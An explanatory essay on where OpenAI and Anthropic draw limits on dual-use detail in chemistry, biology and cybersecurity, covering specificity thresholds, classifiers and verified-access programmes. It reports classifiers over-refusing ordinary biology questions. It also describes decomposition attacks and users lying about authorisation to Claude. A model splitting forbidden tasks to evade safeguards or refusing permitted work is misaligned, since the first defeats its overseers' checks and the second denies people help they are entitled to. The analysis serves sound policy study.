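# Where language model policies draw the line on dual-use technical detail

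## What dual-use technical detail is, and why developers limit it

Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. The term is most common in chemistry, biology and computer security, where specialists often need the same facts to protect people that someone else would need to hurt them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can explain much of this knowledge to anyone who asks. Their developers write rules that aim to let the models explain how dangerous things work, but not how to make or do them. Many of these rules depend on how detailed an answer is.

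### Why a developer can neither answer everything nor refuse whole subjects

Some beneficial research involves working with dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples in explaining why the company withheld most biology from a model it had released to the public that June. When it launched the model, Anthropic similarly said that a single query that helps a security professional or a biologist could be dangerous in other hands.

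A developer may therefore learn little about a question's purpose from its wording. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a scientist who asked Claude for help with a grant application to experiment on the chikungunya virus. Such work can lead to vaccines, but also to more dangerous strains. Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the research because the users had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised their activity, but it remained unsure what they wanted.

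The argument against answering everything is based on what models can now do. Anthropic's assessment is that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the gene-therapy test measured prediction rather than anything harmful, but someone designing a dangerous virus would also want that skill.

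Refusing a whole subject is easier, and Anthropic came close to trying it. At launch it fitted Fable 5 with classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. They passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch on any topic, so most users would have noticed nothing, but people with biology questions did. In August the company narrowed the block, which had been affecting patients and students, and this cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its testing. It said that questions about what a lab result means, what a symptom might be, or how something in a biology course works would now get through far more often.

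Anthropic had expected this and accepted it in order to release the model early, since waiting for a finer classifier would have taken weeks or months. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the guardrails. Developers can release strong models partly because they limit detail. After the August change, Fable 5 still switched models for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use it for their research. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

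OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives a general argument against refusing requests because of their subject. It calls withholding all knowledge that could in theory be misused impractical. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should list the common ones, although a thief could read the same list, but limit the detail by leaving out instructions for carrying them out.

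### A scale of detail

Answers about almost any technical process vary in how much of the work they leave to the reader. Baking bread, which no developer restricts, is one example.

| Step | What the answer contains | For bread |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | What the thing is | A food made by heating a dough of flour and water, usually with yeast in it |
| 2. Explanation | Why it works | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide; kneading links the flour's proteins into a stretchy mesh that traps the gas; heat sets the mesh |
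| 3. Outline | The stages in order | Mix, knead, let rise, shape, let rise again, bake |
| 4. Protocol | Exact quantities and conditions | 500 g strong flour, 350 g water, 10 g salt, 7 g dried yeast; knead 10 minutes; 90 minutes' rise at 24 °C; shape; 45 minutes' rise; 35 minutes in the oven at 230 °C |
| 5. Troubleshooting | Help with a particular failed attempt | The loaf was dense because the kitchen was at 17 °C and the dough had not finished rising; next time wait until it has doubled, whatever the clock shows |

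The description and the explanation together give the general mechanism, meaning what something is and why it works, but not what a person needs to carry it out. The protocol is actionable, meaning specific enough to follow. The outline is harder to classify because its six instructions are enough for a practised baker to make a decent loaf, but not for someone who has never touched dough. Whether an answer is actionable therefore depends partly on who reads it.

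Troubleshooting ranks highest, even though the advice in the table is shorter than the recipe and gives the baker no new quantity to measure. This is because it addresses the reader's own attempt and supplies know-how that recipe writers tend to leave out. The Belfer Center, a policy research institute at Harvard, describes the near-term risk from language models in biology in a similar ascending order, saying that they can help users search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot workflows.

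A specificity threshold is the level of detail on this scale at which a policy requires the model to stop. OpenAI's Model Spec sets its general threshold between overview and recipe, allowing neutral facts but not step-by-step instructions or calculations. The threshold can differ for other subjects. There is none for baking bread, while Fable 5's first biology block was set so low that it stopped even many plain descriptions.

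The scale is continuous, and the table divides it into five rows only for presentation. For example, a writer could make the outline's instruction "let rise" gradually more specific: "somewhere warm", "until it has doubled", "for an hour or two at room temperature", "for 90 minutes at 24 °C". Nobody could say which phrase turned the outline into a recipe. "General" and "detailed" each cover a range of the scale, and two careful readers can agree about both ends while disagreeing about the middle. A rule-writer can set an exact cutoff, for instance by forbidding any temperature in degrees, but that rule would allow "at room temperature" and forbid "at 21 °C", though the two hardly differ.

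Developers also weigh things other than detail, such as the user's stated purpose. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model declines to do a simple calculation, the volume of a sphere, for a user who has said that the sphere is a bomb. In computer security, the limit may depend on the task. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic began to let the model find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. A vulnerability report can be as exact as any recipe and still be permitted, so the scale of detail fits chemistry and biology better than code.

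### Four kinds of document

Developers write about dangerous detail in usage policies, behaviour specifications, classifier rules and safety frameworks. Normally, only behaviour specifications and classifier rules contain a cutoff on the scale.

A usage policy sets out what users may do. Anthropic describes its own as "the rules for what you can and can't do with Claude". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the weapons clause in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). The clause forbids people to develop certain weapons or get round the controls on acquiring them, but it does not specify how much technical detail is allowed. The newest version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic now sorts its requirements into universal standards, high-risk use cases and additional guidelines,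 and states that the prohibitions exclude no industry as such. Developers enforce usage policies against accounts, for example by warning or suspending them. If a thief poses as a shopkeeper to get the list of shoplifting methods, OpenAI treats that as misuse by a person, not misbehaviour by the model.

A behaviour specification describes what a model should say, so it is the natural place to set a limit on how specific answers can be. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a test for a good rule: a reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader would recognise as clearly following or breaking the rule, with room for judgment in borderline cases. OpenAI writes the specification mainly for human readers. It usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, so an answer that departs from the specification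 may only show that training has not caught up.

Anthropic trains a classifier to block content according to a set of rules it calls a constitution, which separates safeguarded content from allowed content. For the August update, its staff rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, used the new rules to build training data, and retrained the classifier on that data. The classifier has learned to apply the rules, but imperfectly. Anthropic also adds a safety margin by blocking some content that is very likely harmless, so a blocked request is not necessarily one the company considers dangerous.

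Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, govern when a model needs stronger protection. Under these frameworks, developers test models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards as the risks rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical report that accompanied the model, includes these evaluations from before its release. A framework does not specify exactly where an answer must stop, but it can lead to different limits for different people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, and only Fable 5.1 is for general use. Developers reserve looser limits for users whose identity and work they have checked, an arrangement known as verified access.

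### Collecting the pieces

Incremental extraction means assembling forbidden information from many answers that are each permitted. Suppose a developer forbids bread recipes. Someone asks how much water a given weight of flour absorbs, a week later asks at what temperature yeast is most active, and later still asks how hot bakers run their ovens. A food-science student might ask any of these questions, and a model that answers each one breaks no rule, but together the answers make a recipe.

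Computer scientists usually call the deliberate version a decomposition attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* with a fraud that OpenAI had reported. People seeking remote jobs under false identities had a model draft cover letters and answer interview questions, and each request looked like ordinary job-hunting.

Most language model services rely on stateless safeguards, which judge each request alone, according to Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They argue that better judgment of individual requests cannot solve the problem of dangerous tasks being split into separate requests, because honest users make the same requests. This conclusion follows almost directly from how they define the problem, since they count only tasks whose every piece a stateless safeguard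 should allow. Experiments are needed to show how many dangerous tasks can be split this way.

A stateful safeguard judges a request together with earlier ones. In Brown and colleagues' version, the provider records each account's questions and answers and blocks the user once the evidence together points to misuse. Keeping these records reduces users' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic be retained for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. By Fable 5.1, it again let eligible business customers use the model without retention until a system that stores the records under the customer's control is ready. A stateful safeguard also depends on knowing which requests are related, and someone gathering information piece by piece can open a second account.

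Stricter safeguards of either kind raise the risk of over-refusal, which is declining a request that the policy is meant to allow. For example, it was an over-refusal when a patient's question about a blood test triggered Fable 5's classifier. The same classifier led Fable 5 to turn away a virologist in August 2026, but that refusal was how the policy was meant to work, however frustrating it was.

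Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with a model than without it. Brown and colleagues give it a formula for a set of harmful tasks *T*:

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

Here *r*_attack is the share of the tasks that a strong, safeguarded model completes accurately under attack, for instance when someone splits the tasks up, and *r*_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked outright. If the attack succeeds on 65 tasks in 100 and the weak model completes 20, the uplift is 45 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the baseline, so the same answer from the same model can count as large uplift against one baseline and almost none against another. Brown and colleagues compare against a weak model that anyone can download. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 compares against other sources such as search engines, and Anthropic's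 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) compares against the harm an attacker would have caused without AI.

A specificity threshold can be clear and still fail to stop someone who gathers details piece by piece. OpenAI's test for a good rule is whether it is worded clearly enough for different readers to place the same answer on the same side of the line. For example, a rule against any answer that contains more than one quantity would easily pass that test, but the bread collector could get around it by asking about four ingredients separately. A ban on anything that would bring this particular person closer to a finished loaf would be hard to apply and often disputed, but it might stop the collector if the judge remembered all the earlier questions.

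## What the written rules say about chemistry and biology

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid help with chemical and biological weapons, but they define the limit differently. OpenAI's Model Spec sets a threshold for how specific an answer can be, and the company has moved and reworded that threshold since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy lists the activities it prohibits users from carrying out, regardless of how detailed the answers are.

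### OpenAI's first draft and the turn to detail

OpenAI's first draft of the Model Spec, released in May 2024, included a rule on information hazards, meaning information that could help someone cause harm. An article from The Verge, mirrored at thevergetoday.pages.dev, quotes the rule. OpenAI barred the model from giving instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also told the model to provide, by default, information that had reasonable uses other than such threats or was "generally easy to find online".

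These two instructions could conflict. If bread were the threat, the first would forbid giving a recipe and the second would allow it, since thousands of recipes are online. OpenAI's attached example was a question about the US Select Agents programme, which regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins. The answer was a single public fact, so the example did not show how to resolve such a conflict.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the draft in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024) and would have split the rule in two, separating catastrophic risks from self-harm. Discussing the draft's separate rule about obeying the law, Mowshowitz pointed out that explaining in general terms how people commit a crime is usually lawful speech in the United States. A model that only obeyed the law could therefore explain a great deal, so OpenAI needed another reason to stop it.

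By October 2025 that reason was the level of detail. OpenAI's shoplifting example shows this change on a small scale. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the approved answer to the shopkeeper simply starts listing common methods. By 2025 OpenAI had added a limit on detail.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, rules out detailed instructions for building a bomb but holds that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the 2025 safety report for the model of that name, argues that a yes-or-no decision based on what the user seems to intend works badly in biology and cybersecurity. The model can often answer a question in these fields safely at a high level, while a detailed answer could help an attacker. OpenAI therefore began to train its models to judge the safety of their own answers, since they can only guess at what a user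 intends.

### The October 2025 rule on the scale of detail

In the October 2025 text, OpenAI forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without detailed step-by-step instructions, calculations or "strategic insights" that could raise the risk.

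On the bread scale, this rule allows descriptions and explanations but not protocols. The outline falls in between because it lists steps with little detail. OpenAI forbids steps only if they are both detailed and actionable, so a literal reader would allow the outline. A more cautious reader could object that it is already step-by-step.

OpenAI's worked example is methamphetamine. The model may give a general overview of the drug, name its chemical components, and describe its dangers and legal status. It may not give a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations, nor may it include the ratios of the components or "integration techniques", which presumably means how to combine them. Without that last restriction, a model could describe the whole process in order and omit the numbers. For drugs, then, the rule seems to exclude most outlines of the process. Readers can easily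 check whether an answer contains a temperature, but they might disagree about what counts as an integration technique.

OpenAI sets a stricter limit for CBRN weapons. It forbids "any steps" related to creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying them, even if the steps are not detailed. In one example, a user asks how to turn a tiny sample of a pathogen into a larger amount, and OpenAI marks an answer that offers only "general steps" as a violation. The model may still give descriptive information, such as confirming that the Select Agents programme regulates the Ebola virus and stating its regulatory tier. It is less clear which explanations are allowed. How a disease affects the body is not a step towards a weapon, but an account of why a production method works comes close to one. The lower threshold for CBRN weapons partly meets Mowshowitz's wish to treat catastrophic risks separately,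 though OpenAI kept them in the same rule as other risks.

"Strategic insights" is the hardest phrase to place, and the rule does not define it. It may mean the kind of know-how that troubleshooting provides, such as judging dough by its size rather than by the clock. But a reader who knows that yeast works slowly in the cold could work out the same advice. A strict judge could therefore treat some explanations as strategic insights too, even though OpenAI intends the model to give explanations.

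When the model refuses a request, OpenAI wants it to offer a safe alternative where possible. If a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the model should decline and then describe the general process engineers follow for remote activation in fields such as robotics. OpenAI believes this conveys the logic of the process without the harmful detail, although remote activation was part of what the user wanted to know about.

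### No exception for history or research

The methamphetamine rule applies in every context, and OpenAI explicitly rules out an exception for informational or historical questions. A historian who asks how a wartime factory made the drug should get the same general overview as anyone else. OpenAI is more lenient about gore and erotica, which the model may produce in appropriate scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts.

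OpenAI's rule also makes no "good cause" exception for research. OpenAI does not explain why in the rule itself, but it does explain why the model must not tailor political arguments to a particular person, even one who asks it to. It notes that otherwise anyone could get around the policy by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. A research exception would have the same problem, because a user could just as easily pretend to be a historian.

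The rule has the highest level of authority in the Spec, so users, companies that build products on the model, and OpenAI's own system messages cannot override it. A drug company, for example, cannot lift the limit by telling the model that all its users are chemists. This makes the rule hard to bypass through persuasion, but it also restricts honest specialists, who are the most likely to need a temperature or a ratio. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it is still exploring how to balance legitimate access against the risk of harm.

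To limit evasion, OpenAI treats forbidden content the same whether a model writes it plainly, backwards, in cipher or in another language. The information-hazard rule has no similar provision for content that a model spreads over several answers.

### Text that the user already has

The one exception is that a model may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, reformat or correct the grammar of text that the user supplies, even if the rules would stop it from writing that text itself. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec already included this exception, as Mowshowitz described in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

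OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little from seeing it in another form, and that many simpler tools can translate or check spelling. Some honest uses, such as content moderation, also require people to sort and label dangerous material. This keeps a form of the 2024 availability test, but without the need to guess whether the public can find the information, because the user has just shown that they have it.

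Everything in the model's answer must come from the user's text. The model may not create or infer missing parts, refine dangerous details, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harm. If bread were forbidden, the model could translate a complete recipe from French, but it could not fill in an oven temperature hidden under a stain, mention that the writer had forgotten the salt, or explain why the reader's last loaf was dense. OpenAI rules out troubleshooting, which is at the top of the scale, even for someone who has the full protocol. The user must also supply the text itself. A title or a link is not enough, because someone can know a book's title without having read it.

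Fragments are harder to judge than complete texts. If a user pastes in separate notes about flour, water, yeast and heat, summarising each note adds nothing, but putting them into a working order might, since the order is part of the recipe. A strict reader would say the model had inferred a missing part, while a lenient one would call it formatting. OpenAI says the model often lacks the context to recognise abuse of the exception, so it may also block particular requests or monitor for unusual activity.

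### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

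Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. The list of absolute commitments, which includes never using the models to help create biological weapons, is unchanged. In explaining what the highest-level rules are for, OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law, which Mowshowitz considers a change for the worse.

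A new subsection, "consider context carefully", could matter for incremental extraction. Newsroom America reports that it covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. A model that remembers a user's earlier questions has more evidence for interpreting later ones. But according to that report, the guidance is meant to help the model understand users better, which is a different task from recognising what someone is assembling from separate answers.

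Mowshowitz also criticised the new examples because the considerations in them all point the same way, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when considerations conflict. Most of the 2025 examples in chemistry and biology have the same problem. Few people would hesitate over whether a model may confirm that a law covers Ebola, or whether it may write out a drug recipe with temperatures. An outline of an ordinary industrial process that someone could also misuse would test the rules much better. OpenAI could publish a few such cases with its verdicts to show how close it has come to meeting its own test for a good rule.

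*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, and identifies eight open problems.

### Anthropic's list of forbidden activities

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on November 12, 2026 prohibits users from designing, synthesising, producing, acquiring, testing or deploying biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or planning to deploy them. The ban also covers the weapons' precursors (the ingredients for making them) and the means of delivering them. A further clause forbids modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality, transmissibility, virulence and resistance to medical treatment.

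This last clause is more explicit than the one it replaced. The old wording, recorded by ConductAtlas in April 2026, mentioned only modifications that help a weapon evade detection or medical countermeasures. The new clause also names how deadly an agent is, how easily it spreads and how long it survives in the environment. Trying to make a pathogen more contagious would probably have broken the old policy too, since it forbade developing biological weapons, but under the new one Anthropic does not have to show that the result would have been a weapon.

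Anthropic's policy concerns what people do with the model, so its prohibitions don't correspond to a level of technical detail. Someone modifying a virus breaks the policy by asking even a vague question for that purpose, while a student can read a full account of how viruses spread without breaking it. Similarly, the clause on drugs forbids using Anthropic's products to "illegally produce" controlled substances, so the same question about a synthesis could break the policy if an unlicensed producer asked it and comply if a licensed manufacturer did. Under OpenAI's rule, both would get the same overview.

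A list of activities can also cover too much. Taken literally, "adjust" covers researchers who weaken a virus to make a vaccine, since they are changing its virulence. The clause appears under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic presumably does not mean to include them, but the text does not exempt them. In the section on computer systems, by contrast, Anthropic expressly permits authorised security research. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. It also states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user has broken the policy.

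A ban on an activity gives a model little guidance about a particular answer. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives the example "Do not assist with the construction of CBRN weapons". This principle alone does not make clear whether a model may provide general facts about such weapons. The guide is about behaviour specifications, and Anthropic does not use its usage policy as one. Anthropic puts the missing distinctions in its classifier rules. Still, a person who reads only the usage policy cannot predict how much detail Claude will give.

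### Four ways to draw the line

The two companies' rules draw on four tests, which differ in what they cover and in how much of the necessary evidence a model has when it answers.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What the model can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the answer | Full recipes, whoever asks for them | Recipes in pieces; short hints that are enough for an expert | The whole of its own answer |
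| Hazard of the topic | Most requests that name a dangerous subject | Pieces that belong to harmless subjects | The subject, if the user reveals it |
| Public availability | New or rare information | Public facts that become dangerous in combination | Very little without searching |
| Purpose of the user | Harmful projects, including those spread over many questions | People who lie about their purpose or keep quiet | What the user writes, and any history the service supplies |

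Under OpenAI's rule, the model compares the detail of its answer with a threshold set by the topic. The threshold is lowest for CBRN weapons and somewhat higher for drugs. A rule based on topic alone would be simpler but can stop patients and students, as Anthropic's first biology block on Fable 5 did. Such a rule is also less effective when a question doesn't mention the topic. For example, a ban on discussing bread would not obviously apply to a question about how hot an oven can get.

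The case for allowing publicly available information is that a model adds little danger by repeating what a search engine would show anyway. This is a sensible point about uplift, and it explains why OpenAI started there. But a complete recipe can be hard to find even when each fact in it is easy to find, and language models are good at collecting, checking and ordering scattered facts. The test is also difficult to apply, because a model may reproduce a fact without being able to identify whether it came from an encyclopedia or from one obscure thesis. Nor does OpenAI accept availability as a defence everywhere, since the Spec's privacy rule requires the model to withhold private information about people even if it is somewhere online.

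Purpose also matters in OpenAI's rules, but mostly as a reason to refuse. The Spec tells the model to assume good intentions unless it has evidence to the contrary. If a user reveals a harmful aim, the model may refuse even harmless help, such as calculating the volume of a sphere. A good aim does not entitle the user to a protocol. This makes sense because anyone can falsely claim to be a chemist, but a stated plan to build a bomb is rarely a pretense.

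Only a purpose test clearly covers incremental extraction. Under Anthropic's policy, someone who designs a weapon using a hundred innocent-looking answers has still used the product to design a weapon. Anthropic also forbids users to create several accounts to avoid detection or get around its safeguards. The wording is adequate, but the model usually lacks the evidence to apply it. OpenAI notes that a model running inside another company's software cannot determine whether there is a separate end user, or what that person does with its answers. In ChatGPT, the oldest messages may drop out when a conversation becomes too long for the model to process. Staff who investigate an account have more information than the model, but in the chikungunya case they still could not determine what the users wanted.

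## What the written rules say about cybersecurity

Anthropic and OpenAI base their cybersecurity rules mainly on permission. Both let users probe or break into a computer system only if its owner has agreed. A model usually can't verify that agreement, so both companies now do much of the checking before the conversation starts, by confirming who the user is.

### Why a limit on detail suits code badly

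Attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A company may hire penetration testers to look for weaknesses in its network, try to break in, and report what they find. To prove that a weakness matters, a tester often writes an exploit for it. OpenAI sorts its customers' security work into categories and puts malware analysis, the study of malicious programs, under both defensive operations and authorised offensive testing. In chemistry, a recipe contains details that an overview doesn't, but a tester's exploit and an attacker's can be the same file, so a limit on detail would have to allow both or forbid both.

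Someone with a faulty program can also run it, read the error message and try again within seconds. The computer therefore provides much of the troubleshooting, which is the top step on the scale of detail, so an outline or a half-working program may help its reader more than an outline of laboratory work would.

Many models now also work as agents, running programs and using websites as well as writing text. A user can give an agent a goal and get back a one-sentence report that the work is finished. That report is a bare description on the scale of detail, although the agent has done the whole job. OpenAI accounts for this in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach "Critical", the level that triggered the company's concern about its newest models, by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal.

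### Permission from the system's owner

Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". It sets the same condition for installing tools that intercept communications and for bypassing security controls such as login systems. The bans on malware and on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, don't mention authorisation. But an exception at the end applies to the whole section. Users may do legal security research, testing and tool development on systems they own or operate, or with the owner's authorisation. They may also do this work within the rules of a bug bounty programme, through which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

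The main computer crime laws in the United States and Britain also depend on authorisation, which is a more definite test than purpose. Investigators may disagree about what a researcher intended to do with a virus, but they can check whether a bank signed a contract with a penetration tester. A language model cannot check this from the conversation alone.

A model could ask users whether they have permission to run a test, but people can lie. In a 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm. A signed letter would be better evidence, though a model that reads a pasted letter can't phone the signer to verify it. A developer could require technical proof instead. Website owners already prove to search engines that they control a site by placing a particular file on it, and an agent could look for a similar file before starting a test.

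That would work for a website, but not for software that many people run. Suppose someone looks for vulnerabilities in a popular program installed on their own laptop. The policy seems to allow this because they own the laptop, but an exploit that works on their copy may also work on everyone else's. Anthropic clearly forbids using it on other people's machines, but the model helped before the user had broken any rule, and it may not be involved in what happens next.

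### What Anthropic's safeguards block

Because Anthropic can't check permission in each conversation, its classifiers look at the kind of task. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an Anthropic help page from before October 2026, divides the tasks the company blocked by default into two groups. "Prohibited use" covers work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. "High Risk Dual use" covers work that defenders do too, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools. Defenders could apply for access to the dual-use tasks.

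The company has since dropped those two labels but kept a similar arrangement. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the work that remains open to all users of its generally available models. A newer version of that page adds the activities the company prohibits even for verified users. The table combines the three pages.

| Status | Kinds of work |
|---|---|
| Open to everyone | Reviewing code for security, working out how someone might attack a system (threat modelling), fixing known flaws, finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, sorting security alerts |
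| Classifiers may block it, but verified users can apply for access | Malware analysis, exploit validation, authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools |
| Prohibited for everyone | Ransomware, bulk theft of data, mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with a stated malicious aim |

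The boundary between the first two rows separates finding a flaw from proving that an attacker could use it. Most readers could apply it more consistently than OpenAI's phrase "strategic insights" in the rules for chemistry and biology, since a request for a working exploit is usually easy to recognise. But the boundary also makes defenders' work harder. A security team with a long list of suspected flaws needs to know which ones are exploitable before it can decide what to fix first. If the team is unverified, Claude may help it list the suspected flaws but not confirm which ones an attacker could use.

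Malware analysis shows that this arrangement depends little on detail. An analyst who finds a hostile program and asks what it does only wants an explanation, which is near the bottom of the scale of detail, but a classifier may still interrupt the request. OpenAI's exception for text that the user already has would permit at least a summary of a dangerous document. Anthropic doesn't say why it treats malware more cautiously, but one possible reason is that the person who wrote a hostile program could use the same analysis to improve it.

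Ownership also comes up in the first row, where Anthropic lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in their "own" source code. A classifier can seldom determine from a piece of code who owns it, and most programs contain parts that other people wrote. Someone assembling an attack may therefore be able to get the first piece, the flaw itself, through a use that Anthropic deliberately allows. Blocking that use would mean refusing ordinary programmers who want to make their software safer.

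Anthropic's usage policy and its safeguards don't match perfectly either. Read literally, the policy's exception allows owners to overload their own server to see whether it copes. But Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier of its verification programme. The company may mean only attacks on other people's systems, but its list of prohibited activities doesn't include that qualification.

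### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Users whose work is interrupted by the classifiers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026, the program had one level of access. It now has three, and each includes Anthropic's strongest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
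| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts in specified ways. From December 15, 2026, for instance, even the lowest tier requires a login method that resists phishing. These security requirements guard against someone stealing an honest user's access, which is a different risk from applicants lying.

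Red Team Access requires evidence of offensive work. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must, among other things, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

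This confirmation is the programme's most direct answer to the problem of checking permission, but it is a promise about all future tests, and Anthropic doesn't check the permission for each one. Verification means that the promise comes from a known organisation with something to lose if it lies. Anthropic also requires data retention, with an exemption for some organisations, so that it can monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Retained records let Anthropic compare a team's activity with the work described in its application, which a stateless safeguard cannot do.

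Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do under Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify.

Anthropic can refuse an applicant who has an owner's full permission. It also considers whether local law could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The programme therefore goes beyond the usage policy's authorisation test, because it partly involves judging who might eventually obtain a capability.

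By default, verified users may work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. A firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. Under the managed-service option, the firm's staff run the model and review the results, and the client receives a finished report or corrected code but not the raw output. This is one of the few places where Anthropic's cyber rules limit what text a person may read. The programme changes nothing outside cybersecurity, and the biology safeguards still apply in every tier.

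Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objects to the whole approach because it lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Individuals are at a particular disadvantage because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets them apply for the access level that includes exploit development. An independent researcher may be as skilled and honest as a large firm's testers but has fewer documents to prove it.

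### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI uses a similar test. Its Cyber Abuse Policy, as quoted on the help page for its Daybreak programme, prohibits using its services to compromise an information system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. OpenAI treats dual-use work as abuse when it is done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation granted. A tester with permission to examine a shop's website, for example, would exceed that authorisation by moving on to its payroll.

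OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers above standard access. Standard users can do threat modelling, code review and patching. Daybreak Blue is for malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability triage and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised testing, including penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic divides the tasks similarly, which suggests that the two companies roughly agree on how risky each kind of work is. Applicants for individual Blue access must verify their identity and, according to OpenAI, own a physical security key for signing in.

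The main difference is that OpenAI also varies access by model. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable model, keeps its standard safeguards for everyone without Red access. A malware analyst with Blue access could therefore ask two OpenAI models the same question and get an answer from the weaker one and a refusal from the stronger. This makes sense if OpenAI is limiting what a model can do for someone, rather than only how much information an answer contains, because a stronger model can do more with the same request.

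Approval loosens restrictions only once an administrator enables Daybreak for the right people or projects, and the user generally has to switch it on for a request. OpenAI also offers specialised cyber models, the newest of which, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval beyond Daybreak Red. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps some safeguards for approved users.

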